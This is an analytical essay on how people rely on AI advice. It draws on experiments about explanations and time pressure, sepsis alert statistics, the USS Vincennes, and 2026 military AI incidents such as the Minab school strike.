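Written reasons can raise accuracy without helping people recognise errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026) asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. They had experience buying or assessing used cars, but none were dealers or professional appraisers. Each participant judged 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of them.

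With written reasons, participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9% without them. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with reasons and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, mainly because participants agreed more often with advice that was usually right.

Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. Seeing the two disagree barely changed people's behaviour, although the researchers had expected it to act as a warning. When the two agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%.

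This agreement was not evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. The same model had also made both assessments. A targeting display that shows "radar: launcher" beside "imagery: launcher" could reassure an officer in the same way, even if the two labels share a source of error.

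The value of such a display depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Across all listings, people with the display followed correct advice 4.9 percentage points more often and overrode wrong advice 6.1 points less often. If the advice is correct three times out of four, that means about 3.7 more correct decisions per 100 from following correct advice and 1.5 fewer from overriding wrong advice. The display would therefore do more harm than good if following wrong advice were more than about 2.4 times as bad as rejecting correct advice.

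Professionals may be harder to persuade than lay people. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises a dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues in which explanations, including some from language models, increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

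Greater agreement can be useful when people ignore a good system. Hildt describes a Danish trial of software that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The software missed fewer cases than the dispatchers did, yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more. They may have disregarded the alerts because the software gave no reasons, though nobody has tested this. They may also have done so because some of the alerts were false.

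### Puzzles and arguments

The effect of an explanation also depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to find the missing panel in visual puzzles. They were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. After they also saw a heatmap or written reasons, their accuracy was about the same, at 48.8%, but their average confidence had risen from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

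The same researchers found the opposite with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty people, split into four groups of 20, each answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct overall | Agreed when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
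| Reasons written by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Reasons written by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Seeing the AI's reasons helped people accept its right answers and avoid its wrong ones, and only the group that saw them was more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. That group still answered incorrectly on more than half of the questions the AI got wrong. The groups were small, but the gain in overall accuracy was large and statistically significant.

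The difference between the tasks is probably that an LSAT question contains its whole argument in words. A reader can check each step of the explanation against the passage and see where it fails. A heatmap over a visual pattern doesn't identify the rule that generates the pattern, so the reader still has to work out the rule.

### When checking is cheaper than starting again

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They give the example of a maze. If the software states only that a way out exists, a person has to solve the maze to confirm it. If it also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall.

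Suppose that working out an answer takes s minutes, checking the software's answer takes c minutes, and the software is right with probability p. Someone who always checks, and starts afresh whenever the check fails, spends on average:

c + (1 − p)s minutes

Checking the software's answer, and doing the task yourself when the answer is wrong, saves time only if the check takes less than p × s, where p is the chance that the software is right and s is the time the task takes without it. If the software is right 90% of the time and the task takes ten minutes, a one-minute check brings the average down to two minutes. But if the only way to check is to do the whole task again, checking saves no time, and a busy person has a strong reason to trust the software blindly or ignore it.

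Fok and Weld compared 29 published results. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did, but a recommendation with a confidence score worked as well without any explanation. Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves after they were public, so knowing the outcomes may have influenced what they counted as verifiable. The LSAT result is a more independent test. They had classed an earlier LSAT-style study as one where explanations did not allow verification, yet the AI's reasons helped considerably in the new one. Verifiability may therefore depend on how well the explanation is written as well as on the task.

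A quoted line from a patient's record can help a doctor check a system's warning. Suppose software warns that a patient must not have penicillin, and shows the line "2019: anaphylaxis after amoxicillin" from a 300-page record. The doctor can open the page and confirm in seconds a fact that might take an hour to find. If the line describes the patient's mother, the doctor can see that too. The doctor doesn't need to know how the software found the line. But no single line can confirm that a patient has *no* allergies, because that requires searching the whole record.

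Suppose an X-ray shows a shadow in the right lung. The software diagnoses pneumonia and its heatmap covers the shadow, but the shadow is a tumour. The heatmap marks the correct place, but it could look the same for either diagnosis. The doctor still has the whole original task of interpreting the shadow, and may feel less need to do it because the heatmap marks a sensible place. The doctor needs evidence that distinguishes pneumonia from cancer, as in Miller's design, which shows evidence for and against each hypothesis.

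A heatmap can still expose an error when it highlights something outside the lungs. But the clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues had that clue and made little use of it. This suggests a limit to the verification argument. An easily seen clue is not enough if clinicians don't know what it implies, or if they still have to make the diagnosis themselves after rejecting the system's answer.

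On this view, a professional deciding one case needs an explanation they can check more than a faithful account of the model's reasoning. Developers do need the faithful account, so that they can find and correct unreliable patterns before any doctor uses the model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that had learned to treat a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death. Its predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed.

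### Links to evidence

If verification is what matters, the obvious remedy is to put the source beside the answer. People will use the source if it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online crowdworkers to fact-check eight claims each, with the help of an AI's verdicts. Everyone could open two source documents in the same window. Some participants also saw written reasons for the verdict, others saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither. All participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

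Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and written reasons made no significant difference to either figure. Participants named the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. But reasons partly replaced reading the evidence, since 83% of participants without reasons opened all of it, compared with 55% to 57% of those with reasons. This did no measurable harm in this experiment. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared whole documents, retrieved passages and a language model's explanation as aids to checking AI answers. The explanation increased reliance on the AI and was associated with poorer detection of its errors.

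Sources can also mislead experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built software that answers dermatology questions and displays passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, saw the software's answers and passages, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

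The table covers the cases where physician and software disagreed and one of them was right.

| | At least one passage seemed to support the software | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Software right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Software wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a passage seemed to support the software's wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. That rate is worrying, but the numbers are small and the passages may not have caused it. The researchers did not vary the passages, and the physicians rated them after seeing the software's answer. A physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to think the passage supported it.

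The physicians would have been right more often if they had always accepted the software's answer. In the left-hand column, their final answers were right in 101 of 144 cases, and the software's in 121. In the right-hand column, theirs were right in 40 of 75, and the software's in 50. So on average they trusted it too little, even though they accepted most of the wrong answers that came with a convincing passage.

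A textbook passage is also harder to check an answer against than a line from the patient's own record. The record can show whether a patient once reacted to amoxicillin. A textbook can give the right treatment for one type of rosacea, a skin disease, but someone must still judge whether this patient has that type, which may take the same expertise as answering the question. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that distinguish a source that proves the answer from one that merely covers the same subject, and that warn when the software found little relevant evidence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes scoring such designs by whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, so a justification that makes people accept both more often would not count as an improvement.

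## What happens when alerts are many and time is short?

A nurse who sees one warning in a shift can easily spend five minutes checking it. If the software raises a hundred, most will get a glance at best, however good the explanation beside them. The number of alerts staff face and the number that are true both depend on the software's accuracy and on how rare the event is.

### The arithmetic of rare events

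Suppose a hospital monitors 1,000 patients, and 2% of them (20 people) will develop sepsis. The software has 80% sensitivity, so it flags 16 of the 20. It also has 90% specificity, which means that it stays silent for 90% of the 980 patients who won't develop sepsis and wrongly flags the other 98. Staff therefore receive 114 alerts. The share that are true, called the positive predictive value, is 14%:

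positive predictive value = true alerts / all alerts = 16 / (16 + 98) = 14%

Most of the alerts are false because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 49 to 1. In a unit where 10% of patients develop sepsis, the same software would raise 80 true alerts and 90 false ones per 1,000 patients, a positive predictive value of 47%.

A hospital can change the number of alerts by moving the threshold, the risk score at which the software raises one. Here is how that might look for the original 1,000 patients:

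| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 95% | 12 | 49 | 8 | 20% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% |
| Low | 95% | 75% | 19 | 245 | 1 | 7% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 4 more cases and adds 49 false alarms, about 12 for each extra case. Lowering it from middle to low catches 3 more cases and adds 147 false alarms, or 49 for each extra case. The low threshold is therefore better than the middle one only if missing a case does more than 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. The harm from a false alarm includes the nurse's time, any needless antibiotics, and the effect on how seriously staff take the next alert, which is much harder to estimate.

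### Why staff ignore alerts

Checking 114 alerts at five minutes each takes nine and a half hours, or about 36 minutes for each true alert. Staff already know about some of the true ones. If doctors are already treating 10 of the 16 patients, only 6 of the 114 alerts are useful, about 1 in 19, so a nurse with other patients waiting can reasonably decide to skip the next alert.

But the nurse can't pick out the 6 useful alerts without checking, because they concern patients nobody suspects of having sepsis and look like false alarms at first glance. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of a sepsis model's alerts in 2023. If staff in the example responded to a random 13% of alerts, they would reach, on average, fewer than one of those 6 patients. This learned habit of ignoring warnings, called alarm fatigue,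 is most dangerous when the hospital relies on the software and has cut back on other checks.

### Two sepsis systems

Those alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, first released in 2018. In the outside evaluation mentioned earlier, the model missed two-thirds of cases and was wrong in about 88% of its alerts. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. Its reported success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Many of its correct alerts were therefore probably of little use.

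Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

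These percentages count patients, and the results are worse for individual alerts. The model recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold many times. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar gap at another site, with a positive predictive value of 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per prediction.

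One way to reduce the number of alerts is to silence repeats. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the number of alerts fell substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. A fixed silence is also risky because a patient who looked well at the first alert may deteriorate two hours later.

The other system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), came from Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at a hospital that had introduced TREWS in 2017, and summarises two years of data from five hospitals.

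| | Epic Sepsis Model, second version | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| When it raises an alert | When the score passes the hospital's threshold | When risk is high and the patient also shows a sign of organ dysfunction |
| What it asks the doctor to do | Depends on the hospital | Confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until there is more information |
| Sensitivity | 60%, set by the researchers | 82% |
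| Share of alerts that were true | 13–26% of flagged patients | 38% of the alerts that clinicians evaluated |

The last two rows can't be compared fairly, because the studies covered different patients and used different methods to decide who had sepsis. But clinicians responded to TREWS unusually often. They entered an evaluation for 89% of its alerts, and for 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues put the usual response rate for such systems at 6% to 45%.

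Waiting for a sign of organ dysfunction works like a second test. Suppose that in the earlier example, 14 of the 16 true alerts and 28 of the 98 false ones concern patients with such a sign. Waiting for it would cut the alerts from 114 to 42, and one in three would be true. Doctors would hear about some patients later, and might never be alerted to the two true cases without the sign. However, they could confirm each alert at the bedside, which the clinicians in the interviews valued highly. Requiring a sign of organ dysfunction isn't enough by itself to make an alert precise, though. The hospital's previous alert required one, along with simple signs of inflammation, but clinicians still found it imprecise. It kept prompting doctors to repeat a blood test even after they had ruled out sepsis.

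TREWS also listed the measurements behind each alert and starred the most important ones. Clinicians had little time to study these, and most didn't understand how the model worked. They trusted it because they had watched it work, colleagues had recommended it, and the developers had answered their questions. So the high response rate may be due as much to how the hospital introduced TREWS as to what the screen showed.

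### What the TREWS study cannot show

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits TREWS with fewer deaths from sepsis, based on what it calls a trial. The systematic review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* more accurately calls it a cohort study. The study compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed promptly with patients whose alert went longer without confirmation, and did not assign patients to these groups at random.

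Prompt confirmation could be associated with higher survival even if it had no effect. Suppose 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis, doctors promptly confirm 80% of their alerts, and 10% of the patients die. Another 1,000 have confusing symptoms, doctors promptly confirm 40% of their alerts, and 20% of the patients die. The death rate would then be 13.3% among patients with prompt confirmation and 17.5% among the rest, even if the speed of confirmation made no difference to anyone. Statistical adjustment can correct for differences in the medical record, such as age or blood pressure, but not for how confusing a patient looked to the doctor or how overstretched the ward was that night, unless someone recorded it. And since every patient in the comparison had an alert, the comparison can't show how they would have done without TREWS.

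Other studies make it plausible that sepsis alerts help patients. In a randomised trial in Thailand, described in the same review, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when emergency staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%).

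### The USS Vincennes

Hospital staff can usually come back to an alert later. On 3 July 1988, the captain of the USS Vincennes had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire before his ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

The official record doesn't support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the airliner. In an endorsement attached to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that this required human judgement. The system's sensor data were accurate, but the crew came to believe something different from what the data showed.

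| | What the ship's systems held | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing | Descending |
| Speed | About 360 knots | 450 knots |
| Transponder | Civilian signal | Military signal as well |
| Type | No identification | Iranian F-14 fighter |

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, explains how the errors arose. The airliner took off 27 minutes late from an airport that Iran's air force also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. An operator picked up a military transponder signal, most likely from an F-14 on the ground at the airport, and attributed it to the airliner. The equipment made this mistake easy because it kept receiving signals from the original distance unless the operator changed the setting by hand. A sailor checked the airline timetable in the dark control room but did not find the flight.

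The captain then asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474. The crew answered that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. This was true, but the computer had merged two records of the airliner under another number and given 4474 to an American jet coming in to land on a carrier. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reported at the time that the large screens the captain was probably watching did not show speed or altitude. He could see an aircraft approaching, but he had to ask someone else whether it was climbing, and the number he used now belonged to the American jet.

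Crowe recommended putting "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, and separating crucial information from the rest so that officers wouldn't have to look back and forth between displays. The Defense Secretary also announced changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

It is uncertain whether a better display would have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted that the correct altitude alone would have changed the decision, because the aircraft was flying straight at the ship, didn't answer warnings, and could have attacked from that height. But Cox writes that the commander of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, saw that the aircraft was climbing steadily and emitting no fighter radar signals, and concluded that it was an airliner. He didn't pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. His judgement shows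 that the evidence was good enough to identify the airliner, but he wasn't in a gunfight, so it doesn't show that the captain of the Vincennes, who was, would have used that evidence.

### Displays built around the decision

The US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) to help avoid such situations. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes tests in demanding coastal scenarios, which indicated that existing systems served even experienced officers poorly.

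Their prototype had six display modules, designed around two ways experts reason. In recognition-primed decisions, an officer matches the situation to a familiar pattern, such as an airliner climbing steadily to its cruising height. In explanation-based reasoning, the officer builds a story that accounts for the evidence and looks for facts that don't fit. A list of current readings supports neither very well, because the officer has to remember earlier readings and combine them mentally, so the prototype combined the data on the screen.

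The prototype improved performance under stress in tests with pairs of officers, one acting as captain and the other as tactical action officer. The tests evaluated the displays as a set, so they don't show how much any single change, such as plotting an aircraft's height over time, would help on its own.

### Petrov's reasoning

Some of the information that exposes a false alarm may not be in the system. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warnings. Petrov's reasoning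 resembles the alert arithmetic. If the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and the system gives a false warning on 1 day in 1,000, there will be about 100 false warnings for every true one. But Petrov later said he had been far from certain, and an officer who dismissed every warning because most are false would also dismiss a real one.

### Experiments on time pressure

Speed remains a worry in the armed forces. US Patriot missile crews had very little time to decide when they shot down allied aircraft in 2003. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

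*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece about the Iran war, cites a Wharton School experiment in which a 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would defer to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. The experiment's results are more complicated than this summary suggests.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 485 participants short reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set to be right on some questions and wrong on others. About half had 30 seconds per question and the rest had no time limit. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 74.6% of the time without a limit and 72.3% with one, so time pressure didn't make them follow it more often.

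The tripled odds come from an analysis that pools this experiment with two others and sorts the same kind of case into three outcomes. The figures for decisions without a time limit are approximate because they are calculated from the changes that Shaw and Nave report.

| When people consulted a wrong chatbot | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | 18% | 6% |
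| Rejected it and still answered wrongly | 6% | 14% |

The odds, which compare the first row with the second, rise from about 4 to 1 to about 13 to 1, almost entirely because correct overrides became rare. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88. Time pressure mainly made people less able to find the right answer after rejecting the wrong one. It also lowered their accuracy when they had no AI, from 46.9% to 32.6%.

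The participants were solving puzzles, and they were not professionals deciding about patients or aircraft. But if the result carries over, a display will do little good when people have seconds to decide if it only makes them doubt the system. They also need a quick way to the right answer.

Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI influenced pathologists slightly more under time pressure. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to use the same experiment, reports that the average weight pathologists gave to the AI's estimates rose from 0.49 to 0.55.

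*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that a time limit made people worse at telling good advice from bad and slightly lowered their accuracy. Participants threatened with losing money also made worse use of advice overall, although they spent 40% longer on their first answer. High stakes may therefore impair people's use of advice even when they have time to think.

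### What still works in seconds

No experiment has compared the main presentation choices under realistic pressure, so this section draws on accidents and simulations as well as laboratory results.

Anything that requires reading is unlikely to work. Clinicians using TREWS showed little interest in its starred measurements, even though they had hours to evaluate an alert. A captain who has four minutes while managing a gunfight won't read a paragraph of reasons or weigh a table of hypotheses.

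Operators are more likely to use a single decisive fact shown on the object it describes. If the display shows "climbing" beside an aircraft, they don't have to calculate, remember or ask another operator anything. The West Point cadets could classify an aircraft within seven seconds from three visible features, so people can use a little evidence quickly if it is in front of them. The display should favour facts that count against the alarming interpretation, such as a civilian transponder signal, because a crew under attack already has plenty of reasons to fear that an aircraft is hostile.

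A label must also keep referring to the same object. If software has to merge two tracks or reuse a number, it should leave the old number unused for a while, or show anyone who looks it up that it now refers to something else. Either measure would have mattered more on the Vincennes than any confidence estimate.

Organizations can make some decisions before an alert arrives. A hospital can decide that a certain alert always leads to a blood test, which a nurse can order in seconds and which does little harm if the alert is false. A navy can set rules for when to fire, but it can't find a harmless first step for every threat. A ship's display can at least show the captain how long it is safe to wait, so that the captain doesn't fire earlier than necessary. The system should also make clear what happens if nobody responds. A sepsis alert can go to a second nurse, but a proposal to shoot at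 an aircraft should lapse unless someone approves it.

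## How does doubt get lost between the system and the person who decides?

The person who decides often doesn't see the system's own output. A commander reads an intelligence report that an analyst wrote with a chatbot's help, and a hospital doctor reads a summary that software drafted from a long record. For example, a system might mark an object as 70% likely to be a missile launcher, based on one nine-day-old image. The analyst writes "probable launcher, recent imagery". A planner enters "launcher" in a target list, and the commander sees a symbol on a map. Each person shortened the information reasonably, but the commander can't see how likely the identification was, or that it relied on a single image taken nine days earlier.

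The finding reaches the decision-maker without its provenance, the record of where the information came from, how old it is and what people or software have done to it. Without that record, a conclusion that depends on several steps looks more certain than it is. If a report depends on four independent judgements, each 90% likely to be right, all four are right only 66% of the time, but a reader who sees only the conclusion can't work that out.

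Sometimes the system has no accurate estimate of its own uncertainty to pass on. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to an Air Force general quoted by Military Times. But in the two best-known cases of 2026, better information existed but didn't reach the people who needed it.

### The Chinese ship

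On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report. The table reconstructs the steps from Ynet's retelling, which is the fullest. The last column is an inference about what each step could hide.

| Step | What CNN's sources described | What the next reader might not see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An analyst at Special Operations Command put information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot | What the manifest itself listed |
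| 2 | The chatbot combined this with public sources and classified signals intelligence, and misidentified the cargo | Which source supported the identification, and how strongly |
| 3 | The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report | That a chatbot had made the identification |
| 4 | The report circulated, and the military prepared to intercept the ship | Any doubts the analyst had |
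| 5 | Officials looked at the report more closely, found the error and called off the operation | |

By step 5, military aircraft were already in the air.

No official has publicly confirmed any of this. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, all four sources described a move towards an interception, but only two said armed personnel were preparing to board. The statement that the report "almost started a war" came from one person. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product.

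Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who apparently accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it against the manifest, but it doesn't fit the officials who acted on the report. They trusted a familiar kind of document, and they can't have been deferring to a machine because they discovered only at the last moment that AI had helped to prepare it.

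Until recently, a report in the standard format was a weak sign of care, because the analyst had to spend time writing it and probably reread the evidence while doing so. Software can now put any text into that format in seconds, so the format no longer indicates care, and the reader has no way to notice the change.

Analysts made such mistakes before AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

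### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The main account of how it happened is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in the Los Angeles Times. An earlier Bloomberg article in the same newspaper, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, traced the intelligence record. The story rests partly on public evidence and partly on what unnamed people told reporters.

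| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | New walls and entrances separated the school from a Revolutionary Guard naval compound | Satellite images |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings were visible from above | Satellite image |
| 2019 | A US analyst noted changes at the site in a tool with no connection to the targeting database | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
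| After 2019 | Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database | The same |
| Before the war | The site, still listed as a Guard facility, went into the Maven Smart System and emerged as a recommended first-day target | Unnamed people involved in the Pentagon's investigation |
| Before the strike | Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the site | The same |

A Reuters investigation, described by Military Times, found that the school also had its own website and social media accounts, so the information that it was a school was public and easy to find.

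The Pentagon has not published its findings. In October 2026, officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A United Nations fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though its conclusion is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

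Stale records were a known problem long before Maven. The database that held the wrong record, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes. At least two systems in which analysts write remarks about imagery have never been connected to it. A congressional watchdog criticised MIDB's "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020, and its replacement is years late. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff needed more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand old targets there.

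Investigators found that some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack, had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often have ideas about such tools that differ from the contract. If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, because staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence had been checked.

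Maven's display may have encouraged this. On a map that merges more than 150 data inputs, a site that analysts confirmed yesterday and one they last confirmed ten years ago will look equally reliable unless the designer shows the dates.

Staff also had very little time. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war, and that this time one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By his figures, assuming 40-hour weeks, the work per target fell from between 52 and 104 hours to about two and a half minutes. Sankar was promoting a product, and other people surely also worked on these targets. But two and a half minutes isn't long enough to find a recent image,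 compare it with an old one and look up the address.

### People or software?

Officials involved in the investigation blame several things, including old intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on Maven. Former military officials who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. They said the compound had probably been on a target list that humans had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed the changes in satellite images and the public information about the school, or had failed to record them. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

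Palantir told Bloomberg, in the article carried by the Los Angeles Times, that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was to blame. The company also maintains that humans select and approve targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

Most of these accounts are compatible. The former officers explain why the record was wrong, and the investigators explain why nobody noticed in February. Some people could have left the record uncorrected for years, and others could then have let it through because they expected the software to flag the error. Palantir's statement concerns who was responsible for checking. If neither the company nor the users thought it was their job, that would explain why nobody checked.

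The evidence that the record was out of date is stronger than the evidence of overreliance. Satellite images support the first claim, and every account agrees on it. The claim of overreliance comes only from unnamed officials, who had direct knowledge of the investigation but could share only part of it. The former officers spoke in March, before the investigators submitted their report, and some of what they said described how targeting normally works. Nobody has shown what Centcom's staff would have done without Maven. They might have struck the school anyway, since their database listed it as a military site. But with fewer targets to prepare, they might have spent longer examining it.

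### Lavender and Somalia

The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected members of Hamas, is about whether the people approving its output checked it at all. The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" early in the Gaza war, although the system made errors in as many as 10% of cases, as Keating summarises. Its sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military contested the account in a statement to the *Guardian* in April 2024, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the military could attack, and that military rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

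These descriptions can both be true, because soldiers can break a rule or satisfy it in a few seconds. The military's defence also depends on what "independently" means, because an analyst who opens the phone records that produced the system's rating will find the same grounds for suspicion. Logs of how long analysts spent on each name, what they opened and how often they rejected a name would be better evidence than either side's description, but the military has not released any.

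Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, looked for an effect of AI in strike results. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when the first Maven software arrived there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
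| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 reflect more strikes and about 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

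Neither part shows what effect Maven had. In the same year, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The government loosened a rule that had required near certainty that no civilian would be harmed, and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Either change could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars couldn't compare strikes with and without it under the same rules. A few very deadly strikes could also change the average a lot.

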